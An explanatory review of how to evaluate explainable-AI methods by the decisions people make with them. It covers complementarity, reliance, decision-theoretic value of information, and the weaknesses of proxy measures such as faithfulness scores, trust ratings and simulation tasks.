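# Judging AI explanations by human decisions, and why the most accurate model can lead to worse ones

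## Judging explanations by the decisions people make with them

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of AI research that tries to explain to people why a model gave a particular output. Researchers judge these explanations by asking people whether they are clear, testing whether people can predict the model's output from them, or computing how short or simple they are. A stricter test is whether people make better decisions with the explanation than without it. This test matters because in medicine, lending and criminal justice, a model often only advises and a person makes the final decision. The outcome therefore also depends on when people accept the model's advice, check it or override it, so the model that predicts best on its own may not lead to the best decisions.

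In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 284,302 hospital admissions to estimate the chance that a patient on an ordinary ward will die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. If the model flags a patient as high risk, the physician who sees the flag can order tests, arrange a transfer, or conclude that the alarm is false and carry on as before. The flag helps or harms the patient only through this choice, which is an advised decision, meaning one that a person makes after seeing a model's recommendation.

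### Kinds of explanation

The flag may come with an explanation, which can take different forms. A feature attribution scores each input by how much it moved the prediction. In an example from Brown and colleagues, the concentration of oxygen the patient was receiving 25.8 hours after admission raised the predicted risk by 4.5 standard deviations more than the average measurement did. A counterfactual example shows a changed version of the case that would have produced a different output. With a slower heart rate, slower breathing, less added oxygen and higher blood pressure, the patient would have dropped below the 95th percentile of risk. A rule lists conditions that are enough to produce the prediction. Here they were a lactate level above 1.4 at 20.4 hours and, at 25.8 hours, an oxygen setting above 21, a breathing rate above 20 and a heart rate above 92. As long as those conditions held,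 changes to the other measurements were unlikely to bring the patient below the cut-off.

For images, the usual form of attribution is a saliency map, a heat map laid over the picture to mark the regions that most influenced the model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, and 37 used some form of attribution. An explanation can also show the person similar cases with known answers, as in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*.

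Language models can also supply a written rationale. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4, now an old model, write step-by-step reasoning towards a diagnosis for radiologists to read. Such a rationale is more text from the model and does not necessarily describe the computation that produced the diagnosis.

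### Accuracy and reliance

Human-alone accuracy is the share of decisions that the unaided person gets right. AI-alone accuracy is the model's own share, and team accuracy is the share the person gets right while using the model. All of them require a ground truth, the correct answer against which someone scores the decisions. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) shows how an experimenter can obtain both a ground truth and a human-alone figure. Five experts graded every possible treatment for a set of written cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Then 228 physicians each treated four to six of the cases, with AI advice on all but one that the researchers picked at random. On the cases without advice the physicians chose an optimal treatment in 106 of 225 decisions, or 47.1%. (The cases were complex ones,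 so the figure says little about routine sepsis care.)

A human-AI team achieves complementarity when it is more accurate than either the person or the model alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) states the same condition in terms of loss, a measure of error, which must be lower for the team than for either the person or the model alone. When there are more than two possible answers, the team may settle on one that neither the person nor the model first proposed.

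Complementarity is a much harder standard to meet than improvement over the unaided person. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, collected earlier experiments in which explanations had appeared to help. In one of them, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 51.1% of the time on their own, and the model was right 87.0% of the time. People using the model with explanations were right 74.6% of the time, which is 23.5 points better than people alone but 12.4 points worse than the model alone.

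The 23.5-point gain can't be attributed to the explanation either, since the people also saw the model's answer. To isolate the explanation's effect, an experimenter has to compare showing the recommendation with the explanation to showing the same recommendation without it. The resulting change in people's average payoff is the explanation's behavioral value. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, which included such a comparison, radiologists who read the step-by-step rationale were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than radiologists without AI, but only 7.2 points more accurate than those who got a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Even the 7.2 points may overstate the effect, because asking GPT-4 for step-by-step reasoning also raised its own accuracy on the 20 cases from 75% to 80%. The model alone outperformed every group of radiologists.

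Accuracy figures don't show how people used the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, separate trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behavior that an observer can record case by case. Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. An agreement rate combines acceptances of correct and wrong advice. In the strep throat study, for instance, participants agreed with the model 76% of the time when they saw similar cases and 63% of the time when they saw feature contributions, but those rates alone don't show which group relied on the model more sensibly. Raees and Papangelis add that someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system can score well without relying on it appropriately, because they aren't telling good advice from bad.

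### Why the task should be the judge

The best-known argument for judging explanations by their use is in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). The paper starts with systems that need no explanation, such as those that sort mail by postal code or prevent aircraft collisions. Explanations are unnecessary when mistakes have no serious consequences, or when people have studied the problem and tested the system for long enough to trust it.

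Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that explanation becomes necessary when the formal statement of the problem is incomplete because the designers have not been able to write down everything they want. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty, such as uncertainty about a missile's position, which engineers can quantify and reason with. They cannot do this for a goal that is missing from the objective. For example, a clinical system might aim to control cholesterol but ignore whether patients will take the medicine, or a lender might want fair decisions but have a notion of fairness too abstract to encode. In either case, high accuracy on the stated objective does not show that the missing goal is met, so someone has to examine the reasons for the model's outputs to see what the objective left out. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore propose to judge an explanation by measuring whether people using it find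 more errors, learn new facts or discriminate less.

If nobody can fully specify the objective, as the argument assumes, it is not obvious how an experimenter can score the decisions. People can often grade particular cases without having a rule for all cases, as the five sepsis experts did. This only partly solves the problem, because the score then covers only the goals the graders had in mind. "Task" is also broader than "decision", since a scientist studying how galaxies form may want understanding and have no immediate decision to make.

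### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three levels according to how close they come to the real use.

- Application-grounded evaluation puts real people on real tasks. Doctors diagnose patients with the system, or students use a homework-hint system and then sit a test. The task may be the exact one or a shortened version that more experts will agree to do. An important baseline is how much explanations written by humans help other people with the same task.
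- Human-grounded evaluation puts people, often laypeople, on simplified tasks. They might pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or say what would have to change for the output to change.
- Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher adopts a formal measure, such as how few features a model uses, and shows that a method scores well on it. This makes most sense when earlier human experiments have already validated that kind of model, when a method is immature, or when an experiment on people would be unethical.

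They accept the cheaper levels of evaluation, but say that a claim should match the evaluation behind it. A researcher who says an explanation helps doctors diagnose should test it on diagnosis or something close to it.

Recruiting professionals is not enough to meet that rule. Brown and colleagues showed realistic ward cases to 39 nurses and physicians, who rated their trust and understanding and re-ranked the measurements they thought important. Feature attributions did best. This is decent evidence of what clinicians value, but nobody in the study decided on a patient's care, and clinicians can value explanations that don't improve their decisions. Among the studies in the review by Ud Din and colleagues, 24 of the 33 that explicitly measured trust found that explanations raised it. Only six explicitly tested safety, chiefly whether explanations keep clinicians from accepting wrong predictions,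 and two of them had favorable results.

Most work on explanation involves no human test. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on the subject and could confirm a human evaluation in 128, or 0.7%. The true share is probably higher, because they checked only the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation", and could have missed a study that referred to "clinicians" instead. Suh and colleagues note that even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at 7%. Their count also includes any kind of human evaluation, even asking people whether a method seems explainable, so papers that measured decisions must be rarer still.

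### A less accurate model that gives better decisions

Judging by decisions also changes how one compares models. Suppose a physician would get 80 of 100 cases right on her own, and she can have one of two models as an adviser.

Model A is right on 90 cases, and nothing distinguishes the 10 it gets wrong from the rest. On any case, the model has a 90% chance of being right and she has an 80% chance, so her best policy is to accept all of its answers, and the team gets 90 cases right.

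Model B is right on only 85 of the 100 cases, but all 15 of its errors fall in a group of 20 cases that she can recognize, perhaps patients with a particular condition. Outside the group B is always right, and she accepts its advice on those 80 cases. Inside the group B is right on 5 of 20, so she decides those cases herself and gets 16 right, which brings the team's total to 96.

| | Model A | Model B |
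|---|---|---|
| Right when the model works alone | 90 | 85 |
| Right where she accepts the advice | 90 of 100 | 80 of 80 |
| Right where she decides herself | no such cases | 16 of 20 |
| Right as a team | 90 | 96 |

With B, the team achieves complementarity, since 96 is above both 80 and 85. With A, it only matches the model's accuracy. Her 10 errors with A all count as overreliance, although she could not have done better by accepting fewer of its answers. The label describes the outcome of a case and does not show that the person was careless.

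The example's most important assumption is that she knows where B fails. If she doesn't, and accepts everything, the team gets 85 cases right and A is the better adviser. If she suspects that B makes mistakes and overrides it on 20 cases chosen at random, she should expect 84 correct decisions. Each case she recognizes in the group where B fails adds 0.55 correct decisions on average, because she is right on 80% of those cases and B on 25%. She therefore has to recognize at least 10 of the 20 for the team to do better with B than with A.

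Learning when a model is likely to be wrong is hard. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call the division between the cases a model gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary, and stress that users have to learn it from limited experience. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), people judged from videos whether blood vessels were stalled or flowing, with an AI assistant's help. Afterwards, 72% said they did not know, or were unsure whether they knew, what types of errors the assistant made. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) found that telling participants the model's accuracy on the kinds of cases it handled badly could raise team accuracy. The benefit depended on whether people could supply the right answer once they knew the model was likely to be wrong.

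The example also takes that ability for granted by assuming that the physician is as accurate on the 20 difficult cases as on the rest. Cases that are hard for a model may well be hard for her too. If she got only 10 of them right, B's advantage over A would be gone. The example also treats all mistakes as equally bad and ignores the time she spends. If the effort of deciding a case herself outweighs 0.3 of a correct decision, the effort of deciding all 20 outweighs the six extra correct answers, and A is again the better choice.

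The example contains no explanation. She knows where B fails, which she could have learned from a colleague or a training session, but that doesn't tell her why B gave a particular output. So the claim that explanations should be judged by the decisions people make with them is separate from the claim that a model's accuracy doesn't determine which model leads to the best decisions. Someone could accept the first claim and still find that, in practice, the more accurate model nearly always leads to better decisions.

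The claim about accuracy is also modest, since it is only that the most accurate model does not necessarily lead to the best decisions. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) makes a comparison to tennis, where the top-ranked singles player is not necessarily the best doubles partner. Arithmetic like that of the 100 cases proves that a more accurate model can lead to worse decisions, for example because its mistakes are harder to anticipate or because people stop checking it. Experiments are needed to find out how often that happens with real models and users.

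## Defining the decision and how much an explanation could improve it

Before running such an experiment, an evaluator has to specify what decision people will make and what counts as a good one. This specification also lets the evaluator estimate in advance how much an explanation could help. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) describes how to do this using statistical decision theory, the study of how to choose well when the facts are uncertain. A revised version of the paper appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

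### Writing down the decision

A decision problem has four parts: actions, states, payoffs and information. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, use the example of a traveler deciding whether to book a flight. The actions are booking and not booking. The states are that the flight will be late or on time, and the traveler doesn't know which. The payoffs give each combination of action and state a score. In one version, booking earns $0.50 if the flight is on time and loses $1 if it is late, while not booking loses $0.50 if the flight is on time and earns $0.80 if it is late. The information is whatever the traveler sees, such as the route, the carrier and a model's prediction, together with how often each of these occurs with a delay. It includes the prior, which is the probability of a delay before the traveler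 knows anything about the particular flight.

If the experimenter leaves out one part, participants may be unable to work out the best choice. Suppose a model is right about 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones, and it predicts a delay. If half of all flights are late, the chance that this one will be late is 80%. If only one flight in ten is late, the chance is 31%, because false alarms about the many punctual flights outnumber correct warnings about the few late ones. Under the payoffs above, the traveler should book whenever the chance of a delay is below about 36%, so the same prediction should stop them from booking in the first case but not in the second. An experimenter who withholds the prior, here the share of flights that are late, cannot fairly accuse participants who book of underreliance, because they had to guess that share.

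The payoffs matter just as much. A participant who follows the payoffs above will turn down a flight with a 40% chance of delay, even though six in ten such flights leave on time. If the researcher scores participants by how often they guess correctly about delays, someone who did what the payment rewarded will be marked wrong on most of these flights.

Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of them, the task had an uncertain state and a correct answer, and the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information to identify the best choice, and three of the 10 did so in only some conditions. In 25 of the 39, the researchers scored decisions by a different rule from the one they used to pay people. Practice may have improved since 2021.

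An underspecified study can still show that explanations made people more accurate, if researchers randomly assigned who saw them. But it doesn't support the claim that either group decided badly, because that claim requires a standard the participants could have met.

Some researchers deliberately leave the payoffs vague, hoping participants will bring their real-world goals. Hullman and colleagues reply that participants in an experiment have no real stake in the decision, such as an important meeting to fly to. Different people will guess at different goals, and the researcher can't tell whether they differ in goals or in skill. This seems right for online volunteers, but less clearly right for physicians treating written cases, who presumably apply their professional standards. Even there, it would help to check that the physicians and their graders had the same standards in mind.

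### What the information is worth

With the problem written down, one can ask how well an ideal reasoner would do. This reasoner sees the information, knows exactly how often it goes with each state, and always takes the action with the highest expected payoff. The average payoff that results is the rational benchmark. The baseline is the average payoff of the same reasoner when it knows only the prior, and the difference between the two is the value of information. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, had earlier defined these quantities for charts. If v is what the reasoner sees, s the state, a the action and u(a, s) the payoff, then:

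benchmark = Σ_v P(v) × max_a Σ_s P(s | v) u(a, s)

baseline = max_a Σ_s P(s) u(a, s)

Suppose a physician has to decide whether a patient should have a biopsy, which removes tissue for examination. The disease is present in 40% of such patients. Guo, Ustun and Hullman score a biopsy as 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is not, and no biopsy as 0.5 either way. If the physician knows only the 40% prior, ordering a biopsy for every patient scores 0.4 on average and ordering none scores 0.5, so the baseline is 0.5.

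Suppose a test is positive for 40% of patients. The probability of disease, and so the expected payoff of a biopsy, is 0.8 after a positive result and 0.133 after a negative one. Leaving the patient alone has a payoff of 0.5, so the physician should biopsy only after a positive result. The benchmark is then 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.62, and the test is worth 0.62 − 0.5 = 0.12.

Out of 100 patients, even the ideal reasoner orders a biopsy for 8 who are healthy and misses 8 who are sick. Nobody with only this test can get a higher average payoff. An evaluator who compares physicians with perfect accuracy would count those 16 mistakes against the physicians.

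Information is valuable only if it changes what the reasoner does. If a positive result raised the probability of disease only from 0.4 to 0.45, a biopsy would still be the worse choice, and the test would be worth nothing even though it carries some information about the disease.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman made the same calculation with hospital records, using chest X-rays as the information, blood-test evidence of heart trouble as the disease, and the same payoffs. The value was again about 0.12, roughly a quarter of their baseline, which they take as a sign that explanations could help with this task.

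### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing from an explanation

An ideal reasoner who already has the model's inputs and its prediction gains nothing from an explanation that a program computes from them. For every combination of inputs and prediction, the reasoner can work out the probability of disease, the best action and the explanation in advance. Seeing the explanation therefore rules out nothing that was still possible, so the probability of disease, the best action and its expected payoff stay the same.

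Guo, Ustun and Hullman derive this result from a theorem that David Blackwell published in the 1950s. One piece of information is a "garbling" of another if it can be produced from the other without knowing the true state. Blackwell proved that a garbling is never worth more than the original, whatever the payoffs. An explanation is a garbling of the inputs and the prediction. The prediction is also a garbling of the inputs, so an ideal reasoner who has seen everything the model saw doesn't need the model. An explanation generated partly at random, as when a language model samples the words of a rationale, is still a garbling as long as the randomness is independent of the true state.

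The result depends on the reasoner having the inputs. If a physician sees only a warning flag and the explanation includes a high lactate level, she learns something about the patient that she could also have learned from the chart.

If a person already has the inputs, an explanation can help only by making up for human limits. Even a careful physician has these limits, because she doesn't know how every combination of measurements relates to the disease, as the ideal reasoner does. Hullman and colleagues divide the shortfall into four losses. In the biopsy case, a physician may start from the wrong prior and think that the disease affects only 10% of these patients. She may misread the test result. She may read it correctly but raise her estimate too little. Or she may arrive at a probability of 0.8 and still not order the biopsy. An explanation that highlights a faint shadow on an X-ray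 might help with misreading, but a sentence in the instructions stating how common the disease is would better correct a wrong prior.

A person also needs some knowledge to judge an explanation by. Someone who knows nothing about the disease or the model can't tell a sensible explanation from a bad one, and benefits only if the explanation directly includes information about the state, such as the probability that the prediction is correct. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They prove that, without assumptions about what people already know of the task, explanations may help them predict the model's output but can't help them recognize its errors or find the right answer. (Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) sets a stricter condition, that the explanation must let people verify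 the answer.)

### Three values to estimate

Guo, Ustun and Hullman define three values of an explanation, and an evaluator can estimate two of them before paying for a trial.

The theoretical value is the benchmark with all the case information, minus the baseline, which comes to 0.12 in the biopsy example. Calculating it requires only past cases with known outcomes. It is the same for every explanation method, because an explanation can at most help people use information that is already in the case. In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman describes this upper bound as a property of the task. If the theoretical value is close to zero, a single fixed action is nearly as good as deciding case by case, and the evaluator should find another task.

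One can also calculate how much of the theoretical value a reasoner could get from the explanation alone. In the X-ray example, showing a similar case with the same or a different predicted label provided more of this value than feature attributions did. All the methods provided far less than 0.12, so people would still have to get most of the information from the case itself. The methods might rank differently when people use them.

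The human-complementary value accounts for how people already use the information. It is the most an ideal reasoner could earn from people's unaided decisions together with the case information, minus the most it could earn from their decisions alone. Suppose the physician orders a biopsy after every positive test and after a random quarter of the negative ones. Her average payoff is 0.565, and a reasoner who saw only her decisions could do no better than copy them. The human-complementary value is 0.62 − 0.565 = 0.055, so she has already captured more than half of the 0.12. In a house-pricing example from an earlier version of their paper, Guo, Ustun and Hullman found that knowing the year of construction, the number of bedrooms and the building material could in theory reduce pricing error by 24.2 percentage points, but by only 9 points beyond what people's own price estimates already contained.

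If this value is small, people may already be using nearly all the useful information in the case, and a trial of explanations will probably show little improvement. Estimating it requires a set of unaided human decisions, which takes fewer resources than a trial. The same reasoning applies to the model's advice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the marginal value of an AI system as what it adds to the information a person already has. This can be close to zero for an expert even when the system would be valuable to a novice.

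Estimating the behavioral value, the change in payoff that people actually achieve, requires a trial. Unlike the other two values, it can be negative, because an explanation can mislead people.

It can also be larger than the other two. A physician who orders a biopsy for everyone earns 0.4, which is below the baseline. If an explanation led her to act like the ideal reasoner, she would gain 0.22, although the theoretical value is only 0.12. The most an explanation can add is the benchmark minus people's current average payoff, and an evaluator who has collected unaided decisions should calculate that too.

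### Comparing the estimates with what people did

In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether human-complementary value predicts which of two models will help people more. They trained two models to estimate house prices with almost the same average error, 14.3% and 14.5%. One used two features that the researchers had disguised as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so its predictions contained information that participants lacked. Its human-complementary value was 4.6 percentage points of error, compared with 2.0 for the other model.

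The 421 participants each priced 12 houses alone and then again with one of the models. The model with more complementary information reduced their error by 6.24 points and the other by 5.96. The difference is in the predicted direction but small. Both reductions were larger than the human-complementary values, presumably because an ideal reasoner would correct people's systematic pricing errors before seeing the model.

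The difference between the models grew (6.94 against 5.31 points) when the researchers also highlighted the features through which the model supplied new information. With the better model, a standard feature attribution did no better than no explanation (5.88 against 5.96). The researchers built the information gap into the task, so this is a proof of concept, and real models may not differ so clearly.

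Explanations can fail to improve decisions much even when there is plenty of room for improvement. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked people to tell human-written Reddit posts from AI rewrites. Half of the posts were AI-written, so the baseline was 50%, and people who saw only the text were right 50.2% of the time. A language model acting as a participant was right 76.4% of the time in an earlier round, so the texts contained a lot of information that people weren't using. With explanations from five ordinary methods, people were still right only 51.2% to 55.2% of the time.

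Another group in the same experiment saw explanations from a language model that Shu and colleagues had trained to lead people to the right answer. They trained it with a simulator that predicts human decisions, which they had built from about 21,000 decisions they collected. This group was right 63.8% of the time. None of these explanations would help an ideal reasoner who has the text, so the gain came entirely from how people responded to them. But it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from explanation in the usual sense. For AI-written posts, 81.4% of the trained model's explanations pointed to signs that people associate with AI, compared with less than 40% for the other methods. The explanations may have worked largely by hinting at the answer, and no group in the experiment saw an openly stated recommendation for comparison.

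Guo, Ustun and Hullman gave a demonstration on auditing language models and also applied their measures to two older studies in which the payoff was only accuracy. One was the experiment on fake hotel reviews. In the other, by Bansal, Wu and colleagues, people judged whether a review was positive or negative.

They found room for explanations to help people detect fake reviews. The measured gains were 7 to 10 percentage points, but highlighting ten random words was enough to gain 7. Random highlights can't show why a model gave its answer, so much of the gain probably came from something else. Perhaps any highlighting made people more willing to accept the model's advice, which would have helped because the model was far more accurate than they were.

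In the sentiment task, explanations had almost no room to improve decisions, presumably because most people can tell whether a review is favorable by reading it. The explanations' failure to help there is therefore weak evidence against them. They might do better on a harder task, but this experiment couldn't show that.

### Where the estimates can go wrong

Often nobody knows the payoffs. In the biopsy example, the value of the test depends heavily on the 0.5 assigned to doing nothing. If that payoff is 0.4, the test is worth 0.16. If it is above 0.8 or below 0.133, the test is worth nothing, because the result never changes the decision. The example also assigns the same payoff to missing a disease as to correctly leaving a healthy patient alone. If doing nothing instead pays 0.2 for a sick patient and 0.7 for a healthy one, the baseline is still 0.5 but the test is worth 0.20.

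Guo, Ustun and Hullman suggest repeating the calculation for a range of payoffs and reporting the lowest value. For this test, the lowest value over all possible payoffs is zero, so the evaluator has to limit the range to payoffs that the people concerned might hold. The same approach can show that one source of information is better than another for every possible payoff, but often neither source is. *Weighted Garbling* (2024) points out that Blackwell's ordering is demanding and leaves many sources impossible to rank. The evaluator then has to choose which payoffs to use.

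For some decisions, even a range of payoffs is not enough. An investor considering an unusual start-up may have no past cases from which to estimate how the information relates to success. Guo, Ustun and Hullman acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to such decisions.

People may also know things that the recorded inputs leave out. A physician who has examined the patient can outperform a benchmark based only on the X-ray. One remedy is to ask people for their own judgment before they see any advice, and to count that judgment as part of the available information. Guo, Wu and colleagues did something similar with chest X-rays and found that radiologists' written reports added information to the predictions of each of five image models, and vice versa. This remedy captures only what people's judgments reveal of their knowledge, and a yes-or-no answer reveals much less than a written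 report or a stated probability.

Images and text cause a different problem. If every X-ray in the data is unique, the ideal reasoner can memorize which outcome goes with each image, and its perfect score is meaningless as a benchmark. Guo, Ustun and Hullman therefore group similar cases into clusters and treat all the cases in a cluster as identical. They choose the clusters that give the highest payoff, provided the reasoner does almost as well on new cases as on those it learned from.

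Clustering discards information. If each cluster contained the same mix of positive and negative tests, the biopsy test would appear to have a value of 0 instead of 0.12, and people who look at the original images could then beat the benchmark. Guo, Ustun and Hullman recommend that participants in the trial also see the clustered version of the information, but few radiologists would want to diagnose a patient from a composite of several people's X-rays, and the result would have little to do with their work. Showing the original images and treating the benchmark as a rough estimate is more practical. A large value on new cases is then good evidence of room to improve, while a small one may only mean that the clusters were too coarse. If any person or model using the same information beats the benchmark on new cases by too much to be luck, the benchmark is too low.

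## Choosing between the real task and a cheaper substitute

Even when explanations could improve decisions a lot, a trial with real decision-makers costs money and takes up experts' time. Most evaluators therefore use a proxy, an easier measurement that stands in for performance on the real task. A proxy works if it ranks explanations, or models, in the same order as the quality of the decisions people would make with them. Most of the tests described below date from 2009 to 2023 and used models that are now old, though people have changed less than models since then.

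### Scores that need no people

The easiest proxies to use are scores that a program can compute. One such score measures faithfulness, or how well an explanation reflects what the model did. A researcher can test faithfulness by planting a cue that the model has to use. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) labeled reviews as positive or negative at random, then changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. Only the articles could reveal the label, and the model was right more than 97% of the time, so it must have relied on them. But its attention scores, which people often read as showing which words mattered, gave the articles just 8.6% of the weight, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words.

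That is good evidence against using attention to find out what this model relied on, but weaker evidence about decisions, because an unfaithful explanation can help people as much as a faithful one. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay people to judge whether an image classifier had labeled pictures correctly. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence, and most also saw an explanation. Some were shown heat maps from GradCAM, a standard method that computes them from the classifier's internal workings. Others were shown heat maps from a program that marks the most prominent object in a picture without using the classifier. On pictures from 1,000 everyday categories, people were right 72.6% of the time with GradCAM and 72.1% with the other maps. On dog breeds, the figures were 60.6% and 61.7%. Neither difference was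 statistically significant.

Another group of scores measures simplicity. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) compared four of them in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, mainly on decision trees, which classify a case through a series of questions about its features. The scores were the average number of steps to an answer, the number of different features used along the way, the total number of nodes in the tree, and the number of features used anywhere in it. The best model by one score sometimes ranked far down by another, so which model counts as simplest depends on the score.

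Lage and colleagues then timed people as they worked out what a model would predict. Different scores seemed to match people's speed on different data sets, but these were only trends, and speed at this task is itself a proxy. Lage and colleagues also cite a case in which doctors preferred longer decision trees to shorter ones.

A model's predictive score can mislead too. Chang, Gerrish and colleagues (2009) studied topic models in *Reading Tea Leaves*. These models find groups of related words, called topics, in a collection of documents and describe each document as a mixture of topics. Researchers usually compared such models by held-out likelihood, the probability a model gives to the words of documents it was not trained on. But people also use topics to browse and summarize collections, so the topics have to make sense to them.

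To measure this, Chang and colleagues invented the word-intrusion task. They took the five most probable words of a topic, added an "intruder" that was improbable in that topic but common in another, and shuffled the six. Eight people then tried to pick out the intruder. Most people would immediately pick "apple" from a list with dog, cat, horse, pig and cow. If the topic's own words have little in common, people can only guess. In one topic about politics, seven of the eight wrongly picked "taxis", which was one of the topic's own five words.

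Chang and colleagues trained three kinds of topic model on 8,447 newspaper articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. The correlated topic model, which accounts for topics that tend to occur together, generally predicted new documents best. With 150 topics on Wikipedia, it ranked the words that appeared in a new document 852nd on average in its list of likely words, compared with 930th for latent Dirichlet allocation, which treats topics as nearly independent. Yet people had the most trouble finding intruders, words inserted from other topics, in the correlated model's topics. The test itself may explain part of this, since an intruder from a closely related topic is harder to spot. Word intrusion is also a proxy, because nobody in the experiment used the topics to decide anything, but it is a better proxy than likelihood for whether people can make sense of the topics.

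### Explanations that look right

Plausibility is how well an explanation matches what a person would have pointed to. A plausible explanation can be wrong about the model, so plausibility does not show that an explanation is correct. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes this problem with heat maps. When a map highlights the object in a picture, a viewer concludes that the network used the object, though it may have used something else. The viewer may also blame the map for highlighting something odd that the network did use. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) includes treating human-annotated explanations as the correct answer among its traps.

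Researchers can automate this comparison if people have already marked the right regions. In the pointing game, a heat map scores a hit if its most intense point falls inside a box someone drew around the object. Two other common scores measure how much the highlighted area and the box overlap. Nguyen and colleagues checked all three against the accuracy of people who used the maps. The correlations, where 0 means no relationship, were between 0.15 and 0.22 for GradCAM on everyday pictures. They were between −0.12 and 0.07 for GradCAM on pictures of dogs and for a second heat-map method on both kinds of picture.

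The low correlations in this test make the scores look like poor guides, but they don't prove that the scores are useless. Nguyen and colleagues calculated the correlations from picture to picture within each method, which doesn't directly show whether a method with a better average score helps people more. As few as two people judged each combination of picture and explanation, which makes the accuracy figures noisy and pulls the correlations towards zero. The test also included only pictures that the classifier had labeled correctly, leaving out the errors that an explanation is supposed to help people catch.

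### Ratings of trust and satisfaction

Evaluators often ask people whether they trust a system, like it or find it helpful. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether favorable answers go with better decisions. Participants looked at 24 photographs of meals and decided whether fat made up more than a given share of each meal's nutrients. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time gave them a recommendation for each meal. It explained half of its recommendations by showing four similar meals and the other half by listing the main ingredients it had recognized.

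Of the 65 people who saw both kinds of explanation, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients and 65% trusted it more. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two. But when the AI was wrong, people answered correctly only 48% of the time if they saw ingredients, compared with 63% if they saw similar meals.

Ratings are also easy to manipulate. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much with misleading explanations as with truthful ones that revealed the bias. A low rating is still useful, because people may ignore a tool they dislike, but it doesn't measure whether they decide well with it.

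### Predicting what the model will do

In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and the model's output, and predicts what the model will do if the input is changed. Both test whether an explanation has helped people learn how the model behaves.

These tests are easy to design badly. Many explanations give away the model's output, and if the model is usually right, people can often predict its output by answering the question themselves. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, avoided both problems. In their forward test, students studied 16 examples of a model's predictions and then predicted its output on new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the new cases again, which still had no explanations. The model was right on half of the new cases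 and wrong on the other half, so knowing the true answer didn't help.

The study tested five explanation methods on film reviews and census records, collecting 2,166 responses from 32 students. Only two improvements were clear. LIME, an attribution method that fits a simple model to the complex one's behavior around a single case, raised students' accuracy on the census records by 11 percentage points. Explanations that pointed to a typical example raised accuracy by about 10 points on the counterfactual test. The margins of error were mostly 8 to 13 points, so the other methods may have helped too.

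The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that these ratings predicted correct answers. For film reviews, one extra point on the seven-point scale was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. That range is consistent with a modest relationship, but not with one strong enough for ratings to replace the test.

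People who can simulate a model, meaning they can predict its output, may still make poor decisions with it because they can predict an error without recognizing it as one. For example, a physician who has learned that a model always flags patients with high lactate can predict those flags and still not know which are false alarms.

Buçinca and colleagues compared simulation with decisions directly. They gave another 183 people the same kind of meals and explanations, told them the true fat content, and asked what the AI would decide. This time 62% preferred the AI that showed similar meals, the reverse of the preference among people who made the decisions themselves. Accuracy at predicting the AI was 64% with both kinds of explanation. When the explanations were wrong, it was 40% with similar meals and 41% with ingredients, so the simulation test gave no sign of the 15-point difference that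 appeared when people made decisions with a mistaken AI. (An evaluator who went by preferences in the simulation task would have chosen the safer explanation, but only by luck.)

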